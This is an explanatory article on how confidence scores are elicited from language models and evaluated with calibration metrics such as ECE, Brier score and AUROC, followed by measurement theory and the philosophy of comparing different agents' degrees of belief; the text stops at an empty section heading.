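# Comparing confidence and calibration across AI models and evaluators

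## What confidence scores and calibration scores are

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that an agent gives as the probability that a claim or answer is correct. The agent may be a language model (a program that generates text), a model that grades another model's answers, or a person. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the claims are true over many cases. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are true. Results for some benchmarks (fixed question sets that developers use to compare models) now include a calibration figure for each model alongside its accuracy.

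Suppose two models answer a question, each saying it is "90% sure", and a leaderboard lists a smaller calibration error for the second. To tell whether the models are equally confident, and whether the second model's 90% deserves more trust, readers need to know how the testers obtained each 90%, which event it is the probability of, and what formula produced the calibration error.

### Four ways to get a number from a model

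The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) prompts five open models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The model writes a short answer and then a number such as 0.9, which a small program extracts from the text. Researchers call this verbalized or stated confidence. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) points out that it is also the kind of confidence users normally see.

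A stated number is still generated text, and it can follow habits of speech. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that models at the time mostly wrote multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and suggests they might be imitating how people talk about confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, whose scores clustered at values like 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 until further training spread them out.

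The second method skips the stated number and reads the model's own arithmetic. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone with access to those probabilities can work out how probable a given answer was. If the answer has $m$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the usual score is their geometric mean, for which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the formula

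$$c_{\text{token}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i\right).$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.684 and their geometric mean is 0.88. The product shrinks with every added token, so a long answer would get a low confidence score just because it is long. The geometric mean removes that effect.

The token score measures the probability of a particular string of words, not the probability that the string is a correct answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model's probability is split between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use this example to explain why they show the model a list of lettered options. Each answer is then a single letter, and the probabilities that their largest models gave to the letters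 were well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that in long chains of reasoning on mathematical problems, individual token probabilities can be close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, while patterns across the whole chain are more informative.

Kadavath and colleagues also proposed the third method, P(True). The model first generates an answer. The testers then put the question and that answinto a new prompt, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "True" as the next token. Because this is the probability of a verdict, it isn't split among paraphrases of the answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities of common variants of each verdict word, such as those with a leading space or in capitals, because different models split text into tokens differently. Kadavath and colleagues got better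 results when they let the model see several of its own attempts before it judged one of them.

The fourth method is repetition. The testers put the same question to the model $n$ times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and take the share of runs that end in the most frequent answer:

$$c_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{f^*}{n},$$

where $f^*$ is the count of that answer. If seven runs in ten give "Canberra", the score is 0.7. This works on closed models too, at the price of many runs and of some rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. Its weakness is that a model can repeat a mistake very steadily. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried 100 trivia questions on two model families. Of the nine errors one model made, four had unanimous support across the samples; for the other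 model it was two of eight. The counts are tiny, but they suffice to show that perfect agreement and error go together without difficulty.

Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets the model begin to state a confidence, stops it after "0.", and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so a model that gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.3 gets a score of $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.92$. This score is finer-grained than any single number the model would have written.

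Nobody has shown that one method is best in general. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the model's own answer probabilities in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all tuned on human feedback. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among samples did. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared stated confidence, P(True) and agreement on 50 hard science questions, and agreement did best on one measure while stated confidence did best on another, with margins of error too wide to tell which method was better. The scores also change with the wording of the prompt, which makes the methods even harder to compare.

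Of these quantities, the stated number is text, two are token probabilities (one for the answer's own words, the other for the verdict "True"), and agreement across runs is a frequency. Each becomes a confidence score only when someone interprets it as the probability that the answer is correct. So if model A gets 0.9 from a stated number and model B gets 0.9 from agreement over ten runs, the two scores don't necessarily mean the same thing.

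### Own answers and shared claims

Even when two confidence scores come from the same method, they can be probabilities for different claims. Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia, and model A answers Canberra with a confidence of 0.9 while model B answers Sydney, also with 0.9. A's score is a probability for "Canberra is the capital" and B's is a probability for "Sydney is the capital", and at most one of those claims can be right.

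These are own-answer confidences: each agent scores the event that its own answer is correct, and the event changes with the answer. A shared-claim probability comes from putting one and the same claim to every agent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, do this by pooling the answers that two models generate and having each model score every answer in the pool, its own and its rival's. In the example, A might give 0.9 to Canberra and 0.05 to Sydney, while B gives 0.2 and 0.8. At last there is a single event to compare on. A puts a higher number than B on Canberra, 0.9 against 0.2. (Whether the two numbers also stand for the same thing in both models is a further matter.)

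The distinction matters when two models give different answers, which is also when someone has to choose between those answers. When the models give the same answer, their own-answer confidences refer to the same event, so the distinction can be ignored.

A chat model's own-answer confidence cannot be treated as a shared-claim probability for whichever claim the model picked. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two versions of a conversation about a multiple-choice question. In one, the answer appears in the model's turn and the user asks how confident it is in "your answer". In the other, the user supplies the same answer and asks about "the answer". Chat models are more confident in the first version. The claim is identical in both, so the extra confidence comes from the answer's place in the conversation.

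A third kind of event, less common in benchmarks, is that the model will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to output the probability of this event, called P(IK) for "I know", before any answer is proposed. Its true value is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. If two models both output a P(IK) of 0.6 on the same question, their forecasts are about different things, because each predicts that model's own success rate.

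### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

To check scores against facts, testers need a correctness label for each case: 1 if the claim is true or the answer right, 0 if not. Write $c_i$ for the confidence score on case $i$ and $z_i$ for the label. An agent is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $p$ that it uses,

$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of cases. A single wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence is very weak evidence of bad calibration, since about one in ten such answers should be wrong when confidence is well calibrated.

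As an example, two imaginary forecasters judge the same 100 claims, 50 of which are true. Forecaster F gives every claim a 0.5 probability of being true. Forecaster G gives 0.9 to 50 claims, 45 of which are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, 5 of which are true.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common summary. Sort the cases into bins by confidence. In each bin take the gap between the share of true cases and the average confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

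$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are true, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean confidence. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of cases. F's claims all fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.5 and half the claims are true, so the gap is 0. G's claims fall in two bins, one with confidence 0.9, where 45 of 50 claims are true, and one with confidence 0.1, where 5 of 50 are true. Both of G's gaps are also 0, so F and G each have an ECE of 0.

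If only 35 of G's fifty high-scored claims were true, the upper bin would have a gap of $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$ and hold half the claims, so the ECE would be 0.10. Some benchmarks instead report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. The same data would give an RMS error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.14$. An RMS figure from one source therefore can't be compared directly with an ECE from another, even though both may be called "calibration error".

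The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and label, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

F is off by 0.5 on every claim, so its Brier score is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. G is off by 0.1 on the 90 claims where its score leaned the right way and by 0.9 on the other 10, which makes

$$\frac{90 \times 0.1^2 + 10 \times 0.9^2}{100} = \frac{0.9 + 8.1}{100} = 0.09.$$

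G's score of 0.09 includes no calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives a set of claims probability $p$, a share $p$ of them are true and score $(1-p)^2$ each, and the rest score $p^2$ each. The average is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at either 0.9 or 0.1. F's score is worse because it gives every claim 0.5. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

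Telling true from false is discrimination, and AUROC measures it alone. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection that can be ignored.) Draw one true claim and one false claim at random. AUROC is the chance that the true one has the higher score, with a tie counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr),$$

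where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of true and false claims, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For F every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, the value for pure guessing. G has 50 true and 50 false claims, hence 2,500 pairs. In $45 \times 45 = 2{,}025$ of them the true claim has 0.9 and the false one 0.1. Another 450 pairs are ties and count as 225. In the remaining 25 the order is wrong. That gives $2{,}250/2{,}500 = 0.90$.

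| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (0.5 on everything) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| G (0.9 or 0.1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of G's scores, to 0.45 and 0.05, leaves its AUROC at 0.90 but raises its ECE from 0 to 0.25. F's scores, conversely, are perfectly calibrated but give no help in deciding which claims to believe.

### Two comparisons

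Saying that B is surer than A compares two confidence scores, while saying that B is better calibrated than A compares two summaries of many scores that have already been checked against labels. On each of the fifty claims where G gives 0.9, G is surer than F that the claim is true, yet the two are equally well calibrated by ECE. With own-answer confidence, two models can be equally sure but differ in calibration. Yang and colleagues imagine two models that give 1.0 to every answer they produce. The one that gets more answers right has the lower ECE and Brier score.

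The first comparison is useful in practice for choosing between answers. A program might put each question to two models and keep the answer with the higher score. This requires scores to be comparable across models, so that if A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.7, A's answer is more likely to be correct. The uses researchers usually have in mind are less demanding. Tian and colleagues mention handing a question to a human expert when the model's confidence is low, and Steyvers and colleagues mention picking which of two questions to pass on to a larger model or a person. Both uses require only that one model's scores be comparable with each other or with a threshold set for that model.

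The second comparison ranks models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by experts and screened so that the leading models of the time would fail them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and computed the RMS calibration error. In the early results, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89 points, so it must have given very high confidence to answers that were nearly all wrong.

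Models have since improved in both accuracy and calibration. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026, the top model answered 54.80% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The second- and third-place entries had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy. If it ranked them by calibration error, a model with only 20.32% accuracy and an error of 34 would place above the current leader. Part of such a difference can come from accuracy itself, as in the example of the two models that always give 1.0.

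The second- and third-placed models are the easier pair to compare because their accuracy is so close and they answered the same questions under the same procedure. Their calibration errors of 20 and 51 suggest that one model's stated confidence is much closer to its success rate than the other's. These errors are averages over all confidence levels, so they do not show how often a model is right when it states 90% confidence. They also do not show whether a model is more confident in the answers it gets right. A model that stated 46.5% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about zero and an AUROC of 0.50, just like F.

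## When a comparison of numbers is meaningful

On fifty of their hundred claims, the imaginary forecaster G gives 0.9 where F gives 0.5. G is not necessarily surer than F, just as a room at 68 degrees is not necessarily warmer than one at 20 degrees. The two rooms are equally warm if the first temperature is in Fahrenheit and the second in Celsius. To compare temperatures or confidence by comparing numbers, one has to know what the numbers represent and which other numbers would have represented it equally well. This is the subject of the representational theory of measurement, which Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace to Hermann von Helmholtz's work on mass and length in the 1880s.

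### From an order to numbers

In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) split measurement theory into two problems. One is to justify assigning numbers to things at all, and the other is to determine how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers.

A representation theorem solves the problem of justification. It starts from things and relations that involve no numbers, for instance a set of claims and the relation "the agent is at least as sure of $x$ as of $y$", written $x \succsim y$. It then gives conditions under which there is a function $f$ from claims to numbers with

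$$x \succsim y \iff f(x) \ge f(y).$$

Elliott (2024) explains in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that two conditions are enough for a finite set. The agent must be able to compare any two claims, and its comparisons must be transitive: if it is at least as sure of $x$ as of $y$, and of $y$ as of $z$, then it is at least as sure of $x$ as of $z$. One way to build $f$ is to let $f(x)$ be the number of claims $y$ in the set, including $x$ itself, for which the agent is at least as sure of $x$ as of $y$. If the agent is surest of P, then of Q, then of R, these claims get the numbers 3, 2 and 1. If it were surer of P than of Q, of Q than of R, and of R than of P, no numbers would work, because P's number would have to be larger than itself.

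A uniqueness theorem describes every other assignment that would have worked. For P, Q and R, the numbers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1, and so would 400, 7 and −2. An admissible transformation is a function that turns one acceptable assignment into another. Here every strictly increasing function is admissible, so the size of the gap between 0.9 and 0.5 represents nothing about the agent.

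Suppes and Zinnes stress that the admissible transformations depend on what the numbers are supposed to represent, so nobody can work them out from the numbers alone. The top model on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 54.80% of the questions correctly. That share is a ratio of two counts, and no other number would represent it correctly. Many readers take the score as a measure of how capable the model is, but as a measure of capability it may convey much less. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes leaderboard rankings as purely ordinal, meaning they show that model A is better than model B but not by how much.

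### Scale types and meaningfulness

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed classifying measurement scales by their admissible transformations, the ways their numbers can be changed without losing the information they represent. The fewer transformations a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | What they preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
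| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | $x \mapsto rx + s$, with $r > 0$ | Order and ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | $x \mapsto rx$, with $r > 0$ | All of the above, and ratios | Mass, length |
| Absolute | Only $x \mapsto x$ | Everything | The number of people in a room |

(Stevens also had a nominal scale, on which numbers only serve as names, like those on football shirts.)

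Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. In Elliott's example, the highest temperature on record in Australia is 50.7°C, more than double the Antarctic record of 19.8°C. In Fahrenheit the records are 123 and 68, and the first is less than double the second. "More than double" is therefore meaningless for temperatures on an interval scale. The Australian record lies about halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water in both units, so that comparison is meaningful.

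"Meaningless" is a technical term here. If someone names the unit, "the Australian record is more than double the Antarctic one in degrees Celsius" is clear and true. Suppes and Zinnes would say it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of unit.

Even the ratio scale for length involves a convention. Elliott describes a scale on which one metre is 2, and you multiply the numbers of two rods, rather than add them, to get their length end to end. Two metres is then 4 and four metres is 16. This scale represents lengths and how they combine just as the metre scale does, but "twice as long" now corresponds to squaring. So a claim that a comparison is meaningful always presupposes a choice of numerical system, such as the one in which joining rods means adding numbers.

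Probability, like length, can be measured on an additive scale. Narens and Luce describe how theorists order events by "more likely than" and, when A and B cannot both happen, treat "A or B" as the counterpart of laying two rods end to end. The probability of "A or B" is then the sum of the two probabilities. Unlike length, probability has a maximum, which is the probability of an event that is certain to happen. An additive scale normally leaves the unit open, but assigning 1 to the certain event fixes the unit and makes the scale absolute. Elliott warns against being too impressed by this kind of uniqueness, since a theorem may yield a single assignment only because its author chose to accept only probabilities. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an event carry the same information as a probability of 0.9, although odds don't add in the same way.

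### Transformations of two agents' scores

Textbook examples mostly concern one scale at a time. When Suppes and Zinnes use two quantities, they let each have its own transformation. They consider the statement that height plus weight is the same for everyone in a group. Converting weight from kilograms to pounds while leaving height in centimetres can make the sums unequal.

Two agents' confidence scores may share a scale, like two thermometers with the same markings, or use different scales, like a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer. If they share a scale, a transformation is admissible only if it applies the same function $\varphi$ to both agents' scores. If their scales differ, A's scores can be transformed by one function, $\varphi_A$, and B's by another, $\varphi_B$.

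Suppose first that F's and G's scores form one ordinal scale. Any strictly increasing function $\varphi$ keeps $\varphi(0.9)$ above $\varphi(0.5)$, so "G is surer than F" is meaningful. For example, raising both scores to the seventh power gives 0.478 for G and 0.008 for F.

Now suppose that each forecaster has a separate ordinal scale. Raising G's scores to the seventh power while leaving F's alone is then admissible. G's 0.9 becomes 0.478, which is below F's 0.5, so "G is surer than F" changes from true to false. G's own order is unchanged, because its other score falls from 0.1 to 0.0000001 and is still the lower of the two. If G's numbers represent only which claims G is surer of than others, the comparison with F has no answer.

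Even if both forecasters use numbers from 0 to 1 and agree that 0 means "certainly false" and 1 means "certainly true", their scores between those endpoints may not be comparable. Taking the seventh power leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but moves every number between them. Shared endpoints do fix a common scale if each agent's scores already form an interval scale, because the only function of the form $rx + s$ that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 has $r = 1$ and $s = 0$. A common scale in this sense therefore requires assuming that the endpoints stand for the same states in both agents and that equal steps between them represent equal differences in confidence.

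Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to compare how well off different people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Arrow's best-known theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to use more information than separate ordinal rankings, including information that makes people's levels of well-being comparable. Similarly, saying that one agent is surer than another requires something that makes their levels of confidence comparable. Philosophers disagree about whether the nature of belief provides this, and the numbers alone are not enough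 to settle the question.

### Why AUROC survives and ECE does not

AUROC depends only on the order of an agent's scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change it. For example, squaring G's scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.1 into 0.01, but every pair of a true and a false claim keeps its order or remains tied, so G's AUROC is still 0.90. Each AUROC is calculated from one forecaster's scores alone, so we can apply a different strictly increasing function to F's scores, or none, without changing either AUROC. "G has a higher AUROC than F" is therefore meaningful even if the two forecasters have no common scale.

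The function must be strictly increasing. Rounding is not, because it can turn two different scores into one. If a model's internal ranking of claims is finer than the few round numbers it writes, such as 0.90 and 0.95, some of that ranking is lost, and its AUROC may differ from what the finer scores would have given. A function that reverses the order, for example by turning 0.90 into 0.10, is not strictly increasing either, so it matters that everyone reads a higher score as more confidence.

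ECE behaves differently. After the squaring, G's upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.81, but 90% of its claims are still true, so the gap is 0.09. In the lower bin confidence is 0.01 and 10% of the claims are true, which is also a gap of 0.09. Each bin holds half the claims, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.90 - 0.81| + 0.5 \times |0.10 - 0.01| = 0.09,$$

where before it was 0. (The Brier score gets worse too, from 0.09 to 0.0981.) The cause is the subtraction inside the formula. The share of true claims is a ratio of two counts, so it is on an absolute scale and stays put when the confidence scores move. Subtracting a confidence score from it makes sense only if the score is a probability on an absolute scale as well. Otherwise the subtraction has the same fault as the sum of height and weight.

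Comparing two ECEs is unsafe even if both agents' scores must go through the same transformation, because the transformation can change which ECE is lower. Suppose two more forecasters, H and K, judge one set of claims, of which 60% are true. H gives 0.8 to every claim and K gives 0.5, so H's ECE is 0.2 and K's is 0.1. Even a ratio scale allows all their scores to be multiplied by 0.75. H then gives 0.6 and has an ECE of 0, while K gives 0.375 and has an ECE of 0.225, so H is now better calibrated than K.

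Comparing average confidence requires weaker assumptions about the scale than comparing ECE, but it still requires more than the order of the scores. If A gives two claims 0.6 each and B gives them 0.9 and 0.2, A's average is higher, at 0.60 against 0.55. Squaring all four scores preserves their order, but B's average is now higher, at 0.425 against 0.36. This reversal cannot happen if the scores share an interval scale, because the only rescaling allowed is to multiply by a positive number and add a constant, which changes both averages in the same way.

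The table shows which statements are meaningful under each assumption about the scores of two agents, A and B. P and Q are claims that both agents have scored.

| Statement | Separate ordinal scales | One common ordinal scale | One common interval scale | Probabilities on an absolute scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is surer of P than of Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A is surer of P than B is | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
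| A's average confidence is higher than B's | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A has lower ECE than B | No | No | No | Yes |
| A has higher AUROC than B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By this test, ranking models by calibration error requires a stronger assumption about their scores than saying that one model is more confident than another. The assumption is easy to overlook because each model's ECE is computed separately, using its own scores, so no step in the calculation compares one model's confidence with another's.

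### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens used his classification of scales to derive a rule that statistical claims must keep their meaning under a scale's admissible transformations. Narens and Luce report that in 1940 most members of a British Association for the Advancement of Science committee declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible, because psychologists had no operation like laying rods end to end. Stevens, whose work on loudness the committee had criticised, answered that measurement depends on the admissible transformations rather than on being able to join objects like rods. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his 1959 table, which lists medians, percentiles and rank correlations for ordinal data, but means, standard deviations and t-tests only for interval scales and above. Under this rule, nobody should average confidence scores that give only a ranking.

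Frederic Lord, a specialist in the theory of mental tests, replied in 1953 with a satire called *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. In it, a professor sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a machine, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. Shirt numbers are only names, so by Stevens's rule their mean is meaningless. A statistician computes it anyway, compares it with the mean of all the numbers in the machine, and shows that such a low batch would be very unlikely by chance. Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson extended the criticism in 1993 with a story about a raffle at a reception, where guests received tickets numbered in order of arrival. When the winning number, 126, was announced, one guest checked it against her own ticket, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. She used the same number first as a name and then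 as a count, and both uses were correct.

Lord's example works because the complaint is about the numbers themselves. If the first-years had claimed that low numbers made them worse players, the mean would not have helped. Suppes and Zinnes improve on Stevens's restriction by making the acceptability of an operation depend on the whole statement in which it occurs as well as on the scale type. Their definition allows any arithmetic on the numbers but rules out certain conclusions.

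An ECE of 9 points means that the numbers a model writes differ from its success rate by 9 points on average. Whether that is true doesn't depend on what the numbers represent, and it is useful to someone who reads a written 90% as a nine-in-ten chance, because it describes how far off that reading would be. The claim that the model misjudges its own reliability, however, is about the state behind the numbers. If the numbers represent only an order, then 0.81 would have represented that state as well as 0.9 did, and the 9 points may come entirely from how the model converts its confidence into numbers.

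### What invariance cannot show

Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. Narens and Luce are more doubtful, and consider it unclear when invariance is an adequate criterion at all. Most obviously, invariance does not show whether the numbers measure what their user thinks they measure. Suppose that a tester replaced G's scores with the number of letters in each claim, and that the true claims in the set happened to be longer. The AUROC could well be 0.90, and applying any strictly increasing function to the letter counts would not change it. It would correctly describe how well length separates true claims from false ones, even though the letter counts have nothing to do with anyone's confidence.

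A meaningful conclusion is not always useful. In *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) ask when conclusions from index numbers are relevant to the decision at hand. Index numbers, such as ECE, condense a lot of information into a single figure. Even if all the scores are probabilities on an absolute scale, a lower ECE will not help a user who needs to know which of two answers to trust. F, for example, has an ECE of 0 because it gives 0.5 to everything.

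There is also the question of how a number on an absolute scale could come out of a model in the first place. Elliott argues that the representational theory is good at explaining how numbers represent a quantity and much less good at guiding the practical work of measuring it. Suppes and Zinnes discuss that work under the name of pointer measurement, with a kitchen scale as their example. The pointer's reading counts as a weight because someone has checked that the pointer's positions correspond to weights established by other means. They complain that psychologists too often use instruments whose readings nobody has checked in this way. (What psychologists call "measurement invariance", the requirement that an instrument work in the same way in different groups of people, is a separate condition, and no calculation with transformed scores can establish it.)

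To measure loudness, Stevens asked people to assign numbers to what they heard, a method he called magnitude estimation, and he took the results to form a ratio scale. Narens and Luce grant that the method gives quite systematic results. They object that Stevens relied on intuition, when only an explicit theory of how people produce such numbers could show that the scale is a ratio scale. Asking a language model for the probability that its answer is correct is the same kind of procedure. Probability is an absolute scale, but we need evidence about the answers to show that the model's numbers are on it.

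## Whether two agents' degrees of belief share a scale

Suppose forecaster G gives 0.9 to the claim that it will rain tomorrow, and forecaster F gives it 0.5. G is surer of rain than F only if some fact about the two forecasters puts their confidence on one scale. Philosophers have looked for that fact in how an agent ranks claims by confidence and in how its confidence affects its choices. In his 2024 book, Elliott calls these the epistemic and decision-theoretic approaches and says he prefers the second.

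### A ranking that fixes the numbers

Comparativism is the view that an agent's ranking of claims by confidence is basic. On this view, G is surer of rain than of snow, and the number 0.9 is only a convenient way to mark where rain stands in G's ranking. The idea has roots in the work of John Maynard Keynes and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, defends a version on which comparative beliefs are primitive and psychologically real, and numerical degrees of belief are not.

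A ranking of three claims barely constrains their probabilities. Comparativists can constrain them further by including compound claims in the ranking. Suppose F also has opinions about a raffle with ten tickets. F is certain that exactly one ticket will win and is equally confident in each. Any probability function that fits F's ranking then has to give each ticket 0.1. If F is exactly as confident that it will rain as that one of tickets 1 to 5 will win, rain gets 0.5. If F is more confident in rain than in tickets 1 to 5 but less confident in it than in tickets 1 to 6, the ranking only places the probability of rain between 0.5 and 0.6. A raffle with more tickets would narrow the range.

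Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, calls an agent's ranking of claims coherent if at least one probability function orders them the same way, and continuous if at most one does. A ranking that is both therefore fits exactly one probability function.

Coherence is quite demanding. De Finetti proposed, among other conditions, that if an agent is surer of A than of B, and C cannot be true alongside either, the agent must be surer of "A or C" than of "B or C". Someone who is surer of ticket 1 than of ticket 2, but surer of "2 or 3" than of "1 or 3", breaks this rule. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that even a ranking that obeys all of de Finetti's conditions may not fit any probability function. A coherent agent must also rank every tautology (a claim true whatever happens) at the top, including long formulas nobody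 would recognise as tautologies. Real agents fall short of this, so the following argument is about idealised ones.

An idealised agent's ranking also makes distances in confidence meaningful. In the raffle, the step from "tickets 1 to 3" up to "tickets 1 to 7" is twice the step from "ticket 1" up to "tickets 1 to 3". The larger step adds tickets 4 to 7, the smaller adds tickets 2 and 3, and F is as sure of "tickets 4 to 7" as of two separate pairs combined. This method uses only F's comparisons and the fact that some claims exclude each other.

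### The equal-endpoints reply

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that if only the order of an agent's beliefs is real, we cannot say that one agent is more confident of a claim than another agent is. They think we need such comparisons, because without them it is hard to explain why one person assents to a claim and another does not. They also object that an ordinal view gives no account of how much surer an agent is of one claim than of another. A comparativist can use the raffle to answer the second objection but not the first, because F's raffle does not connect F's confidence with G's.

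In Elliott's reconstruction, Stefánsson replies that rational agents have something in common at the top and bottom of their rankings.

1. Each agent's ranking of claims by confidence is basic.
2. If the ranking is coherent and continuous, exactly one probability function fits it.
3. Any two rational agents are equally sure of whatever they fully believe, such as a tautology, and equally sure of whatever they believe least, such as a contradiction.
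4. So the distance from bottom to top is the same for both agents, and so is any given fraction of that distance.
5. So G is surer of rain than F if G's probability function gives rain a higher number than F's does.

The conclusion still holds if we change the scale, as long as we change both agents' numbers together. Stefánsson regards F's and G's numbers as parts of one model that have to cover the same interval. Stefánsson also holds that if every model of a real phenomenon shares a feature, we should accept that feature as real.

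The argument depends almost entirely on Premise 3, the assumption that turns two separate interval scales into one. Comparativism itself doesn't imply this premise. G's ranking and F's ranking both put the tautology at the top, but neither compares G's confidence in the tautology with F's.

### Mass and volume

Elliott applies the same steps to mass and volume to show how little the argument achieves without a defence of premise 3. In a finite universe of atoms, objects can be ranked by mass and, separately, by volume. The whole universe is at the top of both rankings, and the empty object, which has no atoms, is at the bottom. If two objects have no parts in common, their combined mass is the sum of their masses, and the same is true of volume. So there is one function for mass and one for volume, each running from 0 for the empty object to 1 for the universe.

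Now assume that the universe has as much mass as volume, and that the empty object does too. A lead block with a thousandth of the universe's mass and a two-thousandth of its volume gets 0.001 on the mass scale and 0.0005 on the volume scale. By the reasoning of steps 4 and 5, the block has more mass than volume.

This conclusion is nonsense, though each step after the assumption is valid. If the endpoints of the two scales are equal, everything between them is comparable. Elliott's point is that the hard part is showing that the endpoints are equal. The fact that the tautology is the same claim for F and for G doesn't show this, because the universe is also the same object in both of its rankings.

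Elliott argues that psychological similarity isn't enough to make G's confidence comparable with F's. Desires play much the same role in different people's lives, but that alone doesn't show that we can compare how much two people want something. This argument answers the natural objection that mass and volume are different kinds of thing, while G's confidence and F's confidence are the same kind.

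A better defence of premise 3 is based on how full confidence affects an agent's preferences. Suppose a gamble gives an agent the better of two prizes if a certain claim is true and the worse one otherwise. An agent that fully believes the claim will value the gamble exactly as much as the better prize, and an agent that gives the claim no credence will value it as much as the worse prize. This is true of both F and G, so perhaps the top of F's ranking is the same psychological state as the top of G's, and likewise for the bottoms.

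Elliott accepts that this makes the endpoints comparable, but he thinks the comparativist must then give up the rest of the theory. Half confidence also has a role in choices, because an agent who is half sure of the claim will value the gamble halfway between the prizes. Quarter confidence has one too. Once the role in choices identifies the states at 0 and 1, it identifies every state in between, regardless of where the claim stands in the agent's ranking.

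### Four cases in which quantities are comparable

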